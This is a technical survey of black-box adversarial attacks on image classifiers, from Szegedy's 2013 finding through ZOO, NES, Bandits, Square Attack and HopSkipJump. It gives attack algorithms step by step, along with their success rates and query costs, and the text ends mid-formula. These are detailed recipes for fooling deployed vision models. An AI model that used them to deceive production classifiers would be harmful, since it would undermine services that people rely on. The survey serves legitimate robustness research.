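# Black-box adversarial attacks on image classifiers: progress since 2017 and the strongest methods in each category

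## What a black-box attack is and how its success is measured

An image classifier, today almost always a neural network, assigns an image one label from a fixed list. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly to make the classifier mislabel it, though a person would notice little or no difference. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) introduced the term and reported that, for every network and image tested, a barely visible change could make the network mislabel the image.

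They had access to those networks' parameters, so theirs was a white-box attack. A black-box attacker wants the same result without the parameters. At most, the attacker can send images to the classifier under attack (the target model) and read its outputs. Sometimes the attacker cannot test any images on it before sending the final one.

### The perturbation budget and the goal

Let x be a clean image with true label y, written as d numbers between 0 and 1, one for each colour channel of each pixel. The attacker adds a change δ under the constraint

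$$x^* = x + \delta, \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \epsilon, \qquad x^* \in [0,1]^d.$$

Here ε is the perturbation budget, and p specifies the norm used to measure the change. Nearly all work on classifiers uses one of two norms. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value, max |δᵢ|. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, √(Σ δᵢ²). An ℓ∞ budget lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to ε, while an ℓ2 budget limits the overall change but lets the attacker concentrate it in a small patch.

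Budgets in the two norms do not convert directly into each other, and how they compare depends heavily on image size. Common values are ε = 0.03 for ℓ∞ (just under 8 of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file) and ε = 3 for ℓ2. On a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, moving every value by 0.03 gives an ℓ2 length of about 11.6, far over the ℓ2 budget. On a 32 by 32 colour image, the same change has an ℓ2 length of about 1.7, so the ℓ2 budget is the looser of the two. Neither norm measures what a person sees, but researchers use them as stand-ins so that attacks can be compared.

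An untargeted attack succeeds when the target model assigns any wrong label, f(x*) ≠ y, while a targeted attack succeeds only when the model assigns a label t chosen beforehand, f(x*) = t. With 1,000 classes, an untargeted attack can succeed with any of 999 labels but a targeted attack with only one, so their success rates are not directly comparable.

### The white-box steps that later attacks borrow

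A large share of published black-box attacks are white-box attacks with the gradient replaced by something else, so this section describes the white-box steps first.

Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change, in ℓ2 length, that would produce a chosen wrong label. They approximated it with L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, by minimising a weighted sum of the size of the change and the network's loss on the wrong label. This worked but was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the search with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

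$$x^* = x + \epsilon \,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Here θ stands for the parameters and J for the loss that training minimises, usually cross-entropy. The gradient gives the direction in which changing each pixel value raises the loss, and FGSM moves every value by the full budget in that direction.

Goodfellow and colleagues explained why such a crude step works by considering a model whose output is a weighted sum w·x. Adding a change η shifts the output by w·η, and under an ℓ∞ budget of ε the shift is largest when η = ε sign(w). If the n weights have average magnitude m, the output moves by εmn. This shift grows with n while ε stays fixed, so thousands of invisible changes add up to a large change in the output. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough for the same reasoning to apply. They also pointed out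 that random noise with zero mean has an expected effect of zero on such a sum. The attack therefore depends on the direction of the change, which a black-box attacker does not know.

One step has limits. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), a survey, gives FGSM error rates on the ImageNet photographs of roughly 63% to 69% for budgets anywhere from 2 to 32 brightness steps. Sixteen times the budget bought very little, because the gradient at the clean image is a poor guide far away from it. The iterative version (I-FGSM) takes smaller steps of size α and recomputes the gradient after each:

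$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(x_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x_t, y)\big)\Big), \qquad x_0 = x.$$

The operator Π_ε brings the image back inside the budget. For ℓ∞, it clips each value to within ε of the original and to the range from 0 to 1. Projected gradient descent (PGD) uses the same update, usually from a random starting point inside the budget, and allows other norms. For ℓ2, the step follows the gradient divided by its length instead of the gradient's sign. For a targeted attack, the attacker replaces y with t and reverses the sign of the step to lower the loss on t.

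Attackers who can read the target's confidence scores often prefer the margin loss to cross-entropy. Write f_j(x) for the score the target gives class j. The margin is the score of the true class minus the highest score among the others,

$$\Delta(x^*) = f_y(x^*) - \max_{j \neq y} f_j(x^*),$$

and the attack minimises max(0, Δ). If the target gives the true class 0.70 and its nearest rival 0.20, the margin is 0.50, and the attack has won once another class overtakes the true one. The targeted margin is the highest score among the classes other than t, minus the score of t. Some attacks take the logarithm of each score first, a variant that Bhambri, Muku and colleagues (2019), in *A Survey of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Computer Vision Models*, record for one of the early score-reading attacks.

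### How the field began

The 2013 paper by Szegedy and colleagues had already reported the finding that led to black-box attacks, which is that adversarial examples computed for one network can also fool others. They split the MNIST handwritten digits into two halves, trained small networks on each, and tested examples computed for one network on the others. At the smallest distortion that fooled the first network every time, the examples fooled a differently sized network trained on the same half 26.2% of the time, and a network trained on the other half 5.9% of the time. When the distortion was increased by about 40% on average, these rates rose to 98% and 43%, while Gaussian noise of the increased size caused less than 3% error. A change that only just fools one model is therefore unlikely to fool another, and transfer attacks still use all the distortion they are allowed.

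In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) used transfer to attack models they could not inspect. They had the target model label a small set of images and trained a substitute network on those labels. They then used the substitute's derivatives to generate new images in the directions where its output changed fastest, had the target label those as well, and repeated the cycle. Querying with random noise had not produced a useful substitute. Adversarial examples computed on the substitute fooled a network hosted by MetaMind, an online deep-learning service, 84.24% of the time, and models hosted by Amazon and Google 96.19% and 88.94% of the time. The researchers did not know the Models' architectures, but the services had trained the models for the researchers' own accounts, so the experiment did not test the attack on a product in use. A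 follow-up, *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), extended the method to other kinds of model, such as support vector machines and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

A model that the attacker has full access to and uses as a stand-in for the target is now usually called a surrogate. The strongest white-box attack is not necessarily the best one to use on a surrogate. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the kinds of adversarial examples hardest to resist through adversarial training (training a model on such examples) are also less likely to transfer. I-FGSM in particular tends to overfit the surrogate, and much of the later work on transfer tries to prevent this.

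### What the attacker may have

The categories of black-box attack differ in what the target model returns and whether the attacker has a surrogate model. A query means sending the target one image and recording its output.

| What the target returns | Attacker without a surrogate | Attacker with a surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing before the final image | Almost no known attack | Transfer attack |
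| The predicted label only | Decision-based (hard-label) attack | Surrogate-assisted query attack |
| Scores of the top k labels | Score-based attack, adapted | Surrogate-assisted query attack |
| Scores of all labels | Score-based attack | Surrogate-assisted query attack |

How much an attacker can learn about the margin depends on what the model returns. If it returns all its scores, the attacker can compute the margin for any goal. The top two scores are enough for an untargeted attack, since until the attack succeeds the true class is in first place and its strongest rival in second. They are little help in a targeted attack whose chosen label starts in 600th place, because that label's score is not returned. A label alone reveals only the sign of the margin, so an attacker who changes an image slightly and gets the same label back learns almost nothing about whether the change helped.

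*SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), whose taxonomy of attacker knowledge uses the same levels, gives a face-recognition tool that answers only match or no match as an example of label-only access. Commercial services mostly fall in the top-k row. Google has no reason to return a score for each of Cloud Vision's tens of thousands of possible labels, and models from the image-recognition company Clarifai return at most 200 labels. Full scores are realistic when there are few classes, or when the attacker owns a device that runs an encrypted copy of the model and can query it without limit.

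The attacker's data also matters. A surrogate may be trained on the same data as the target, on partly overlapping data, or on unrelated data, and an attacker with only a handful of images cannot train a useful one. Overlap still matters when the attacker downloads a pretrained model, because whoever trained it chose the data. Most published transfer attacks assume full overlap, typically with the surrogate and target both trained on ImageNet. This assumption favors the attacker when the target is a company's private model, so results obtained under it are best read as upper estimates of success against such models.

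### The usual tests

Most attacks are tested on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, and attacks use all or some of its 10,000 test images. ImageNet has over 14 million photographs, but the standard classifiers sort images into the 1,000 classes of its 2012 competition. Attacks that query the target usually run on 1,000 images from that competition's validation set, one per class. Transfer attacks mostly use a separate set of 1,000 images, each 299 by 299 pixels, from an adversarial-attack competition at NIPS 2017.

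For *BlackboxBench*, a benchmark of 59 black-box attacks, Zheng, Yan and colleagues (2023) drew five different samples of 1,000 ImageNet images, one per class. Average results barely changed between samples, and the ranking of methods stayed the same. Results varied widely between images within a class, however, so a figure computed on 50 or 100 images is much less reliable.

Zheng and colleagues use typical budgets. They allow untargeted query attacks 10,000 queries per image and targeted ones 100,000, because most targeted attacks would not fool the target model on even one image with 10,000. The perturbation budgets are 0.03 (ℓ∞) and 3 (ℓ2), as in the example above. They double both for targeted transfer attacks, whose success rates would otherwise be even lower. For targeted attacks, they choose the label that the target model ranks in the middle for each image. Choosing a random label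 or the least likely one would change the difficulty.

### Success rates and query counts

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of images on which an attack reaches its goal within its budgets. It should be calculated only over images that the target labelled correctly before the attack. A standard ResNet-50 mislabels about 24% of clean ImageNet validation images, so an untargeted ASR calculated over all of them would be about 24% even with no attack. For transfer attacks, the ASR is the only result reported, usually as an average over several targets.

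Decision-based attacks generally start from an image that the target already mislabels, far from the original, and use their queries to reduce the distance. Some papers therefore report the distance that remains after a fixed number of queries. Others count an attack as successful when the distance falls below ε, which gives an ASR comparable with those of other attacks.

To measure how many queries an attack needs, papers report the average query number (AQN) and the median query number (MQN), both computed over successful attacks only. This makes AQN misleading when two attacks differ in success rate. Suppose attacks A and B each run on the same 100 images with a budget of 10,000 queries. A succeeds on 60 images at 200 queries each. B succeeds on the same 60 at 150 each, and on 35 more at 2,000 each. B's AQN is about 832 and A's is 200, although B succeeds on more images and uses fewer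 queries on the 60 they share.

| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| ASR | 60% | 95% |
| AQN (successes only) | 200 | 832 |
| MQN (successes only) | 200 | 150 |
| Average with failures counted at 10,000 | 4,120 | 1,290 |

B beats A on 95 images and ties on the five where both fail, yet B's AQN is four times as high because it includes the 35 hard images that only B solved. The median happens to rank the attacks correctly here, but it also leaves out failures. If both attacks had solved only 40 easy images and B alone had solved 55 hard ones, B's median would have been 2,000 queries.

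Charging each failure the full query budget removes the distortion, and a table that gives only ASR and AQN is enough to work it out:

$$\text{average with failures} = \text{ASR} \times \text{AQN} + (1 - \text{ASR}) \times \text{query budget}.$$

The result depends heavily on the query limit. If the limit were 100,000 and neither attack had any further successes, the figure would be 40,120 for A and 5,790 for B. It can therefore only rank attacks that ran under the same limit. When two attacks have nearly equal success rates, their AQNs can be compared fairly without adjustment.

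## Attacks that read the confidence scores

An attacker who can read the target's scores can compute the margin after every query and tell whether a small change helped before the label flips. Two kinds of attack use this, and neither needs a surrogate. Gradient estimation approximates the gradient from differences between scores, then takes the usual white-box steps. Random search uses no gradient and instead tries random changes, keeping those that reduce the margin. Gradient estimation appeared in 2017, and random search overtook it in 2019.

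### One pixel value at a time

The most direct way to estimate a gradient is to raise one pixel value slightly, lower it slightly, and compare the two losses. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, built an attack on this idea. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, which means optimisation that uses only a function's values and never its derivatives. For pixel value i, the estimate is

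$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}.$$

Here e_i is a change to value i alone, h is 0.0001, and f is the margin computed on the logarithms of the scores. Chen and colleagues used logarithms because a well-trained network often gives one class nearly all the confidence, which makes changes in the other scores hard to detect.

Estimating a full gradient takes two queries for each value in the image. Inception-v3, the network ZOO attacks on ImageNet, uses colour images of 299 by 299 pixels, which contain 268,203 values. A single gradient would therefore require 536,406 queries, and an iterative attack may need hundreds of gradients. ZOO instead estimates the slope for 128 randomly chosen values at each iteration and updates only those. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues also searched for the change at a resolution of 32 by 32 pixels and enlarged it to fit the image, which left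 3,072 values to optimise. For a hard image, they raised the resolution in stages and sampled more often from regions where the change was already large.

ZOO minimises the squared ℓ2 length of the perturbation plus a weighted loss, with no fixed limit on the perturbation's size. Chen and colleagues took this formulation from a strong white-box attack by Carlini and Wagner. On CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded on all images in the untargeted test and in 96.8% of targeted attempts. Its untargeted perturbations had an average ℓ2 length of 0.20, against 0.18 for the white-box attack. On 150 ImageNet images, its untargeted success rate was 88.9% and the average length was 1.20, about three times the white-box attack's 0.37.

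Chen and colleagues reported running times instead of query counts, but their settings imply the counts. The limit of 1,500 iterations, with 128 slopes each and two queries per slope, allows 384,000 queries per ImageNet image. Their only targeted test on ImageNet used one deliberately hard image, a bagel that had to be classified as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded at iteration 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries. ZOO nearly matched a white-box attack on small images, but it would need too many queries to be practical against any service that charges for queries or limits them.

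### Random directions

Most of ZOO's cost comes from measuring each value separately. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, instead changed all the values at once, in random directions. Their method uses natural evolution strategies (NES), an older technique for optimising without derivatives. The attacker draws n directions u_i from a normal distribution, queries the target a small distance σ along each direction and the same distance the opposite way, and computes

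$$\hat g = \frac{1}{2n\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[P(x+\sigma u_i) - P(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i,$$

where P(x) is the score of the class of interest. For small σ, the bracket is close to 2σ times the inner product of u_i with the true gradient. Directions along which the score rises steeply therefore get a large weight in the sum, and the errors cancel out on average as n grows. The attacker then takes a PGD step using the sign of the estimate.

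With practical values of n, the estimate is poor but still good enough for an attack. A hundred random directions in 268,203 dimensions yield a vector whose cosine with the true gradient is only about 0.02. To test how much accuracy an attack needs, Ilyas, Engstrom and Mądry (2018), in *Prior Convictions*, gave FGSM the correct sign for a random 20% of the values and random signs for the rest. At ε = 0.05, the single step still fooled an ImageNet classifier on more than 60% of images.

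Ilyas and colleagues tested targeted NES attacks against Inception-v3 on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a random target class for each image and an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 0.05. The attack succeeded on 99.2% of the images with a median of 11,550 queries, under a cap of one million. They reported that it needed two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks such as ZOO.

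They also adapted NES for classifiers that return only the top label and its score. The target class's score would be missing if the attack started from the original image, so it starts from an image of the target class instead. It then alternates between moving this image as close to the original as it can while the target class remains the top label, and taking NES steps that raise the target class's score. The attack succeeded on 93.6% of images with a median of 49,624 queries, roughly four times as many as when the classifier returns every score.

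### Prior knowledge about the gradient

In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas and colleagues proved that NES is almost equivalent to least-squares estimation, which is the best an attacker can do without prior knowledge of the gradient. Reducing the number of queries further therefore required such knowledge, and they identified two regularities an attacker could use. Gradients at successive steps of an attack have a cosine similarity of about 0.9. Neighbouring pixels also tend to have similar gradients, so averaging the gradient over square tiles preserves much of its direction.

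Bandits, named after the branch of optimisation it borrows from, carries an estimate v of the gradient from one round to the next. In each round, the attacker makes two variants of v by adding and subtracting the same small random vector, then queries the classifier on the image shifted along each variant. The attacker moves v towards the variant that raised the loss more, then changes the image along v. The estimate has one entry per colour channel for each tile of 6 by 6 pixels, so it is about 36 times smaller than the image. Each round uses two queries, whereas NES used 100 samples per step in the same ℓ∞ comparison.

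In untargeted attacks on Inception-v3 with a limit of 10,000 queries, NES failed on 22.2% of ImageNet images under the ℓ∞ budget. Carrying the estimate over between steps reduced failures to 11.6%, and adding the tiles reduced them to 4.6%. The tiles helped more under the ℓ2 budget, where the corresponding rates were 34.4%, 30.4% and 15.5%. On the images that NES had solved, Bandits needed an average of 703 queries instead of 1,735 for ℓ∞, and 999 instead of 2,938 for ℓ2. On VGG-16, however, Bandits failed more often than NES under the ℓ2 budget (17.2% against 11.6%), using settings that Ilyas and colleagues had tuned for Inception-v3. An attacker with a surrogate can use its gradient as another prior, as the later attack PRGF does.

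### Only the signs

FGSM uses the sign of each gradient entry and ignores its size. Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly (2019), in *There are No Bit Parts for Sign Bits in Black-Box Attacks*, concluded that the attacker need not estimate the size either. If q is a vector of +1s and −1s and g is the gradient, a small step along q changes the loss in proportion to

$$q \cdot g = \sum_{i=1}^{n} q_i g_i.$$

Each sign contributes to this sum independently of the others, so an attacker can flip a block of signs and learn from one query whether the flip helped overall.

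SignHunter starts with an arbitrary sign vector and flips all of it, then the first half, the second half, each quarter in turn, and so on. It keeps a flip if the loss does not fall and otherwise undoes it. Flipping a block tends to raise the loss when the gradient entries with wrong signs have a larger total magnitude than those with right signs. If all n entries have the same magnitude and the starting guess is right in exactly the first half of the positions, SignHunter finds every sign in three queries, while flipping signs one by one would take n + 1.

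SignHunter is guaranteed to be at least as effective as FGSM after roughly 2n queries (about 536,000 for ImageNet), as long as the loss is close to linear over the step. With a limit of 10,000 queries, the smallest blocks it can finish testing contain about 65 values each, and it finishes them after 8,191 queries. It usually succeeds well before that, partly because every query uses a step of the full size ε and so is itself an attempt at an adversarial example. This makes SignHunter similar to random search, although Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly presented it as gradient estimation.

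In its paper's experiments, SignHunter had 3.8 times fewer failures than earlier attacks and used 2.5 times fewer queries, averaged over MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and both norms and counting each failure as 10,000 queries. It was weaker under ℓ2 because it changes every pixel value by the same amount and cannot concentrate the change on the pixels that matter most. On CIFAR-10, with an ℓ2 limit of about 0.5 for pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, it succeeded on 79% of images with an average of 692 queries. On ImageNet under ℓ2, Bandits was more query-efficient for any success rate above about 35%.

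### From small steps to the corners of the budget

*ZOO*, NES and Bandits all spend queries on learning a direction before moving. *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) introduced SimBA, which moves as soon as a query shows an improvement. The attacker fixes a set of mutually perpendicular directions of length 1, which can be single pixel values or the cosine waves used in image compression. *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) gives the rule: pick an unused direction at random, try a step of size α forwards or backwards along it, and keep whichever lowers the score of the true class. For a targeted attack, the step has to raise the score of the chosen class. Because the directions are perpendicular, the change after T steps satisfies

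$$\|\delta_T\|_2^2 \le T\alpha^2.$$

The bound keeps the change small, but it also means SimBA can be slow, since with α = 0.2 a change of ℓ2 length 5 takes 625 successful steps. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) pointed out in *Square Attack* that SimBA also cannot undo a poor step, because no later direction can cancel it. When they ran the cosine version of SimBA with an ℓ2 budget of 5 and a limit of 10,000 queries, it failed on 35.5% of images against Inception-v3 and on 7.9% against VGG-16.

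Moon, An and Song (2019), in *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, began at the other extreme, with the whole budget in use from the start. By the same linear reasoning that supports FGSM, the best change lies at a corner of the box of allowed images, where every value moves by +ε or −ε. The attacker then only has to decide which values go up. As Bhambri and colleagues write out the problem, the task is to find the set S of values that maximises

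$$F(S) = f\Big(x + \epsilon\sum_{i\in S}e_i - \epsilon\sum_{i\notin S}e_i\Big),$$

where f is now the loss. Moon and colleagues used a local search designed for functions with diminishing returns, in which adding a value to a small set helps at least as much as adding it to a larger set that contains the small one. A neural network's loss carries no guarantee of this, so the justification is partly empirical. The search divides the image into a coarse grid, decides the sign of each block, then refines the grid and repeats. Their attack succeeded on 98.5% of ImageNet images against Inception-v3 at ε = 0.05, with an average of 722 queries.

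### Square Attack

Square Attack also keeps the perturbation at or near the corners of the ℓ∞ budget, but its squares can overlap and appear anywhere in the image instead of being fixed to a grid. The untargeted ℓ∞ version works as follows.

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. For each stripe and each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random. Query the result and record the margin.
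2. Set the side of the square so that it covers 5% of the image. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, this gives a square of 50 by 50.
3. Place the square at random. For each colour channel, choose +ε or −ε at random, and set every value in the square to its original value plus that amount, clipped to the range from 0 to 1.
4. Query the new image. Keep it if its margin is lower than the lowest so far, and otherwise discard it.
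5. Stop if the target mislabels the image. Otherwise, place another square, halving its area after 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000 iterations. By the end, the square in the example is 3 pixels wide.

Each proposal uses one query, and every image submitted uses almost the full perturbation budget. Unlike SimBA, Square Attack can undo a mistake, because a later square may cover an earlier one. Shrinking the squares works like reducing a step size, with large changes early on and fine corrections later. Step 4 depends on genuine scores, so some defences falsify them.

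The ℓ2 version needs a different proposal because enlarging the change in one place leaves less budget for the rest of the image. The attacker picks two square windows at random, removes the existing change from one, and uses the freed budget to add a new change in the other. The new change has two peaks of opposite sign that fade towards the edges. Andriushchenko and colleagues chose this pattern because successful ℓ2 changes tend to be concentrated in small, high-contrast areas.

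### Why large squares suit convolutional networks

A convolutional network slides small filters over the image. In the first layer, a filter w of s by s pixels multiplies the values beneath it by its weights and adds them up. If the attacker changes values by at most ε inside a region R, the filter's output at a given position changes by at most

$$|z| \le \epsilon \sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,R} |w_{ij}|,$$

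where the sum runs over the filter's weights that lie over R. The bound is largest when the whole filter fits inside R. Andriushchenko and colleagues proved that, for a given number of changed pixels, a shape as close as possible to a square has room for the most such positions.

With 100 changed pixels and a 3 by 3 filter, a 10 by 10 square contains 8 × 8 = 64 complete filter positions, a 4 by 25 rectangle contains 2 × 23 = 46, and a 2 by 50 strip contains none. Scattered pixels would also contain almost none. This argument covers only the maximum possible effect on the first layer, so it gives a reason to use squares but doesn't prove that they are best for the whole network.

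Andriushchenko and colleagues checked it by changing one design choice at a time. They attacked ResNet-50 on ImageNet at ε = 0.05, and every variant succeeded on practically all images, so the query counts are directly comparable.

| Changed pixels | Signs | Starting change | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered | One per colour channel | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
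| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour channel | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour channel | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

Keeping the changed pixels together matters far more than their exact shape. With one sign per channel, switching from scattered pixels to a rectangle lowers the mean number of queries from 339 to 93, and switching from a rectangle to a square lowers it only to 73. For squares, using one sign per channel halves the mean. These results fit the finding in *Prior Convictions* that neighbouring pixels have similar gradients, so Square Attack benefits from the same regularity as Bandits without estimating gradients.

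The stripes are effective by themselves. Against VGG-16, the median number of queries was 1, so at least half of the successful attacks ended before the attacker placed any squares.

### The figures from 2017 to 2019 side by side

The table lists the main results by year. The target model in all the ImageNet rows is Inception-v3. The last column uses the formula from the previous section and counts each failure as 10,000 queries, the limit.

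| Year | Attack | Source of the figures | Test | Norm, ε | ASR | AQN | Average with failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | ZOO | Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ℓ2, no fixed ε | 100% | Not reported | – |
| 2017 | ZOO | Chen and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ2, no fixed ε | 88.9% | Not reported | – |
| 2018 | NES | Ilyas and colleagues | ImageNet, targeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.2% | Median 11,550 | – |
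| 2018 | NES | Re-run for *Prior Convictions* | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 77.8% | 1,735 | 3,570 |
| 2018 | Bandits | *Prior Convictions* | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 95.4% | 1,117 | 1,526 |
| 2018 | Bandits | *Prior Convictions* | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ2, 5 | 84.5% | 1,858 | 3,120 |
| 2019 | SignHunter | Al-Dujaili and O'Reilly | CIFAR-10, untargeted | ℓ2, 0.5 | 79% | 692 | 2,647 |
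| 2019 | SignHunter | Re-run by Andriushchenko and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.0% | 471 | 566 |
| 2019 | Parsimonious | Moon and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 98.5% | 722 | 861 |
| 2019 | SimBA | Re-run by Andriushchenko and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ2, 5 | 64.5% | 651 | 3,970 |
| 2019 | Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ∞, 0.05 | 99.7% | 197 | 226 |
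| 2019 | Square Attack | Andriushchenko and colleagues | ImageNet, untargeted | ℓ2, 5 | 92.9% | 1,100 | 1,732 |

The ZOO rows are not comparable with the others, because an attack without a fixed ε can always use a larger change on a difficult image. The targeted NES row and the CIFAR-10 rows are also not comparable with the rest. The remaining rows are untargeted ImageNet attacks, with one group at ε = 0.05 for ℓ∞ and another at ε = 5 for ℓ2. Both budgets are well above the values of 0.03 and 3 that are common elsewhere, so every figure in these groups looks better than it would at the smaller budgets.

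Even within a group, small differences mean little. When Andriushchenko and colleagues ran Bandits under ℓ∞, it succeeded on 96.6% of images with an average of 957 queries. The Bandits paper reported 95.4% and 1,117. Square Attack's lead is much larger than this difference. From NES to Square Attack, the average number of queries, including failures, fell about sixteenfold under ℓ∞ in less than two years. Progress was slower under ℓ2, where Square Attack still failed on 7.1% of images.

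Under ℓ2, SimBA averaged fewer queries than Square Attack (651 against 1,100) only because it failed on over a third of the images. On the images where SimBA, Bandits and Square Attack all succeeded, SimBA averaged 647 queries and Square Attack 352.

### What newer methods have to beat

By 2020, untargeted attacks on undefended convolutional networks at ε = 0.05 almost always succeeded. Square Attack had a failure rate of 0.0% on both ResNet-50 and VGG-16, using an average of 73 and 31 queries respectively. Later methods can save some queries in this setting, but a real advance has to be demonstrated under smaller budgets, in targeted attacks, or on models trained to resist attack. Andriushchenko and colleagues claimed that Square Attack's clearest lead was in untargeted attacks.

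Newer attacks without a surrogate, as of 2025 and 2026, continue to use random search and gradient estimation. Superpixel Attack is a random search that changes superpixels, groups of adjacent pixels with similar colours, instead of squares. Power-homotopy optimisation estimates gradients. Like other homotopy methods, it starts with a heavily smoothed version of the problem and gradually reduces the smoothing. Diffusion-guided attacks use a diffusion model, a kind of image generator, to guide the search.

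Square Attack is the safer choice as the category's reference method until one of these newer methods beats it with the same ε, target models and query limit, and with failures counted, preferably in a comparison run by people other than the new method's inventors. The attackers would also need equal knowledge. Superpixels come from the image itself, so they give the attacker no outside information. But a diffusion model has learned from a large collection of images, and if these resemble the target's training data, the attacker gains some of the advantage of a surrogate classifier without having one. A win for a diffusion-guided attack would therefore not show that it searches better than Square Attack.

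## Attacks that see only the predicted label

Square Attack keeps any change that lowers the margin. The predicted label stays the same until the margin reaches zero, so a decision-based attack cannot detect this progress and cannot work outwards from the clean image in small steps.

Random guessing also works poorly. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang et al., 2026) measured how strong random noise must be before a ResNet-50 mislabels an ImageNet photograph. Gaussian noise needed an average ℓ2 length of 49, about ten times what a budget of ε = 5 allows.

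Decision-based attacks start from an image that the target model already mislabels and work back towards the original. Labels become informative at the decision boundary, where the prediction changes. A small random move there keeps the wrong label about half the time and restores the right one otherwise, so each query gives close to one bit of information, the maximum for a yes-or-no answer.

### The Boundary Attack's random walk

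*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) presented the Boundary Attack as the first effective label-only attack on ImageNet-scale networks. The untargeted version starts from random noise, which it redraws until the classifier gives it a wrong label. The targeted version starts from any image that the classifier assigns to the chosen class.

In each round, the attack makes a random sideways move that keeps the distance to the original image constant, then a small forward move toward the original. If the target still mislabels the result, the attack continues from there. Otherwise, it draws a new random direction. When the boundary is nearly flat at the scale of the sideways move, about half of those moves should keep the wrong label. The attack shortens the sideways move when far fewer do and lengthens it when half or more do. It tunes the forward move in a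 similar way and has converged once the length of that move shrinks to zero.

The perturbations were similar in size to those of white-box attacks. On ResNet-50, the median squared ℓ2 distance was less than half that of the Carlini and Wagner attack, but a third larger than that of DeepFool, another white-box method. The attack needed about 1.2 million queries per image, averaged over 20 images. Brendel and colleagues noted that far fewer queries are enough for a change that people barely notice. Their targeted example started from a photograph of a Dalmatian. After about 10,000 queries, people would call the image a cat, but the network still labelled it a Dalmatian.

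### HopSkipJump

The Boundary Attack wastes most of those queries because it keeps no record of the directions it rejects. A rejected direction is still useful, since its opposite probably leads deeper into the region of wrong labels. HopSkipJumpAttack (HSJA), from 2020, uses this information in three repeating steps.

1. **Binary search.** Test the midpoint between the mislabelled image and the original, keep the half that contains the boundary, and repeat until reaching a point x_t just on the mislabelled side.
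2. **Direction.** Draw B random directions u_b of length 1 and query the target at x_t + ρu_b, where ρ is small. Set φ_b to +1 if the target mislabels the result and to −1 if it does not, then compute

$$\hat v = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\varphi_b\,u_b.$$

3. **Step.** Move from x_t along v̂ by the current distance to the original divided by √t, where t is the number of the round. Halve the step until the target mislabels the result, then return to step 1.

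The average v̂ approximates the direction perpendicular to the boundary. HSJA subtracts the mean of the φ_b values to reduce noise, and its ℓ∞ version follows the sign of v̂. Step 3 usually moves the image away from the original, but the next binary search moves it back toward the original along a different line, which meets the boundary at a closer point. About half of the queries in step 2 return the true label, which hurts the attacker wherever such queries carry a higher penalty than others.

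To illustrate one full round, suppose an image has only two values, and let (a, b) be the changes to them in brightness steps. The original is (0, 0), and the target mislabels every image for which 3a + 4b is at least 25. The closest such image is (3, 4), at a distance of 5. The attacker knows neither this rule nor the closest image, and starts from (14, 2), at a distance of 14.1. Binary search leads to (7, 1), at a distance of 7.07. The attacker then tries four directions from that point.

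| Direction | Change in 3a + 4b per unit moved | Target's label | Contribution to the sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.6) | +4.8 | Wrong | (0.8, 0.6) |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | +1.4 | Wrong | (−0.6, 0.8) |
| (1, 0) | +3.0 | Wrong | (1, 0) |
| (0, −1) | −4.0 | Right | (0, 1) |

The average is (0.3, 0.6), about 10 degrees from the true perpendicular, (0.6, 0.8). In the first round, the step is as long as the current distance, so the attacker moves 7.07 units to about (10.2, 7.3), which the target mislabels. The next binary search ends at about (4.2, 3.1), reducing the distance from 7.07 to 5.24, close to the minimum of 5.

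### What the missing scores cost, and QEBA's smaller search space

Four directions are plenty in two dimensions, but an ImageNet image has far more. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, give a formula for how good such an estimate is. If an attacker adds up q random, mutually perpendicular directions in d dimensions, each with the correct sign, the cosine between the sum and the true direction satisfies

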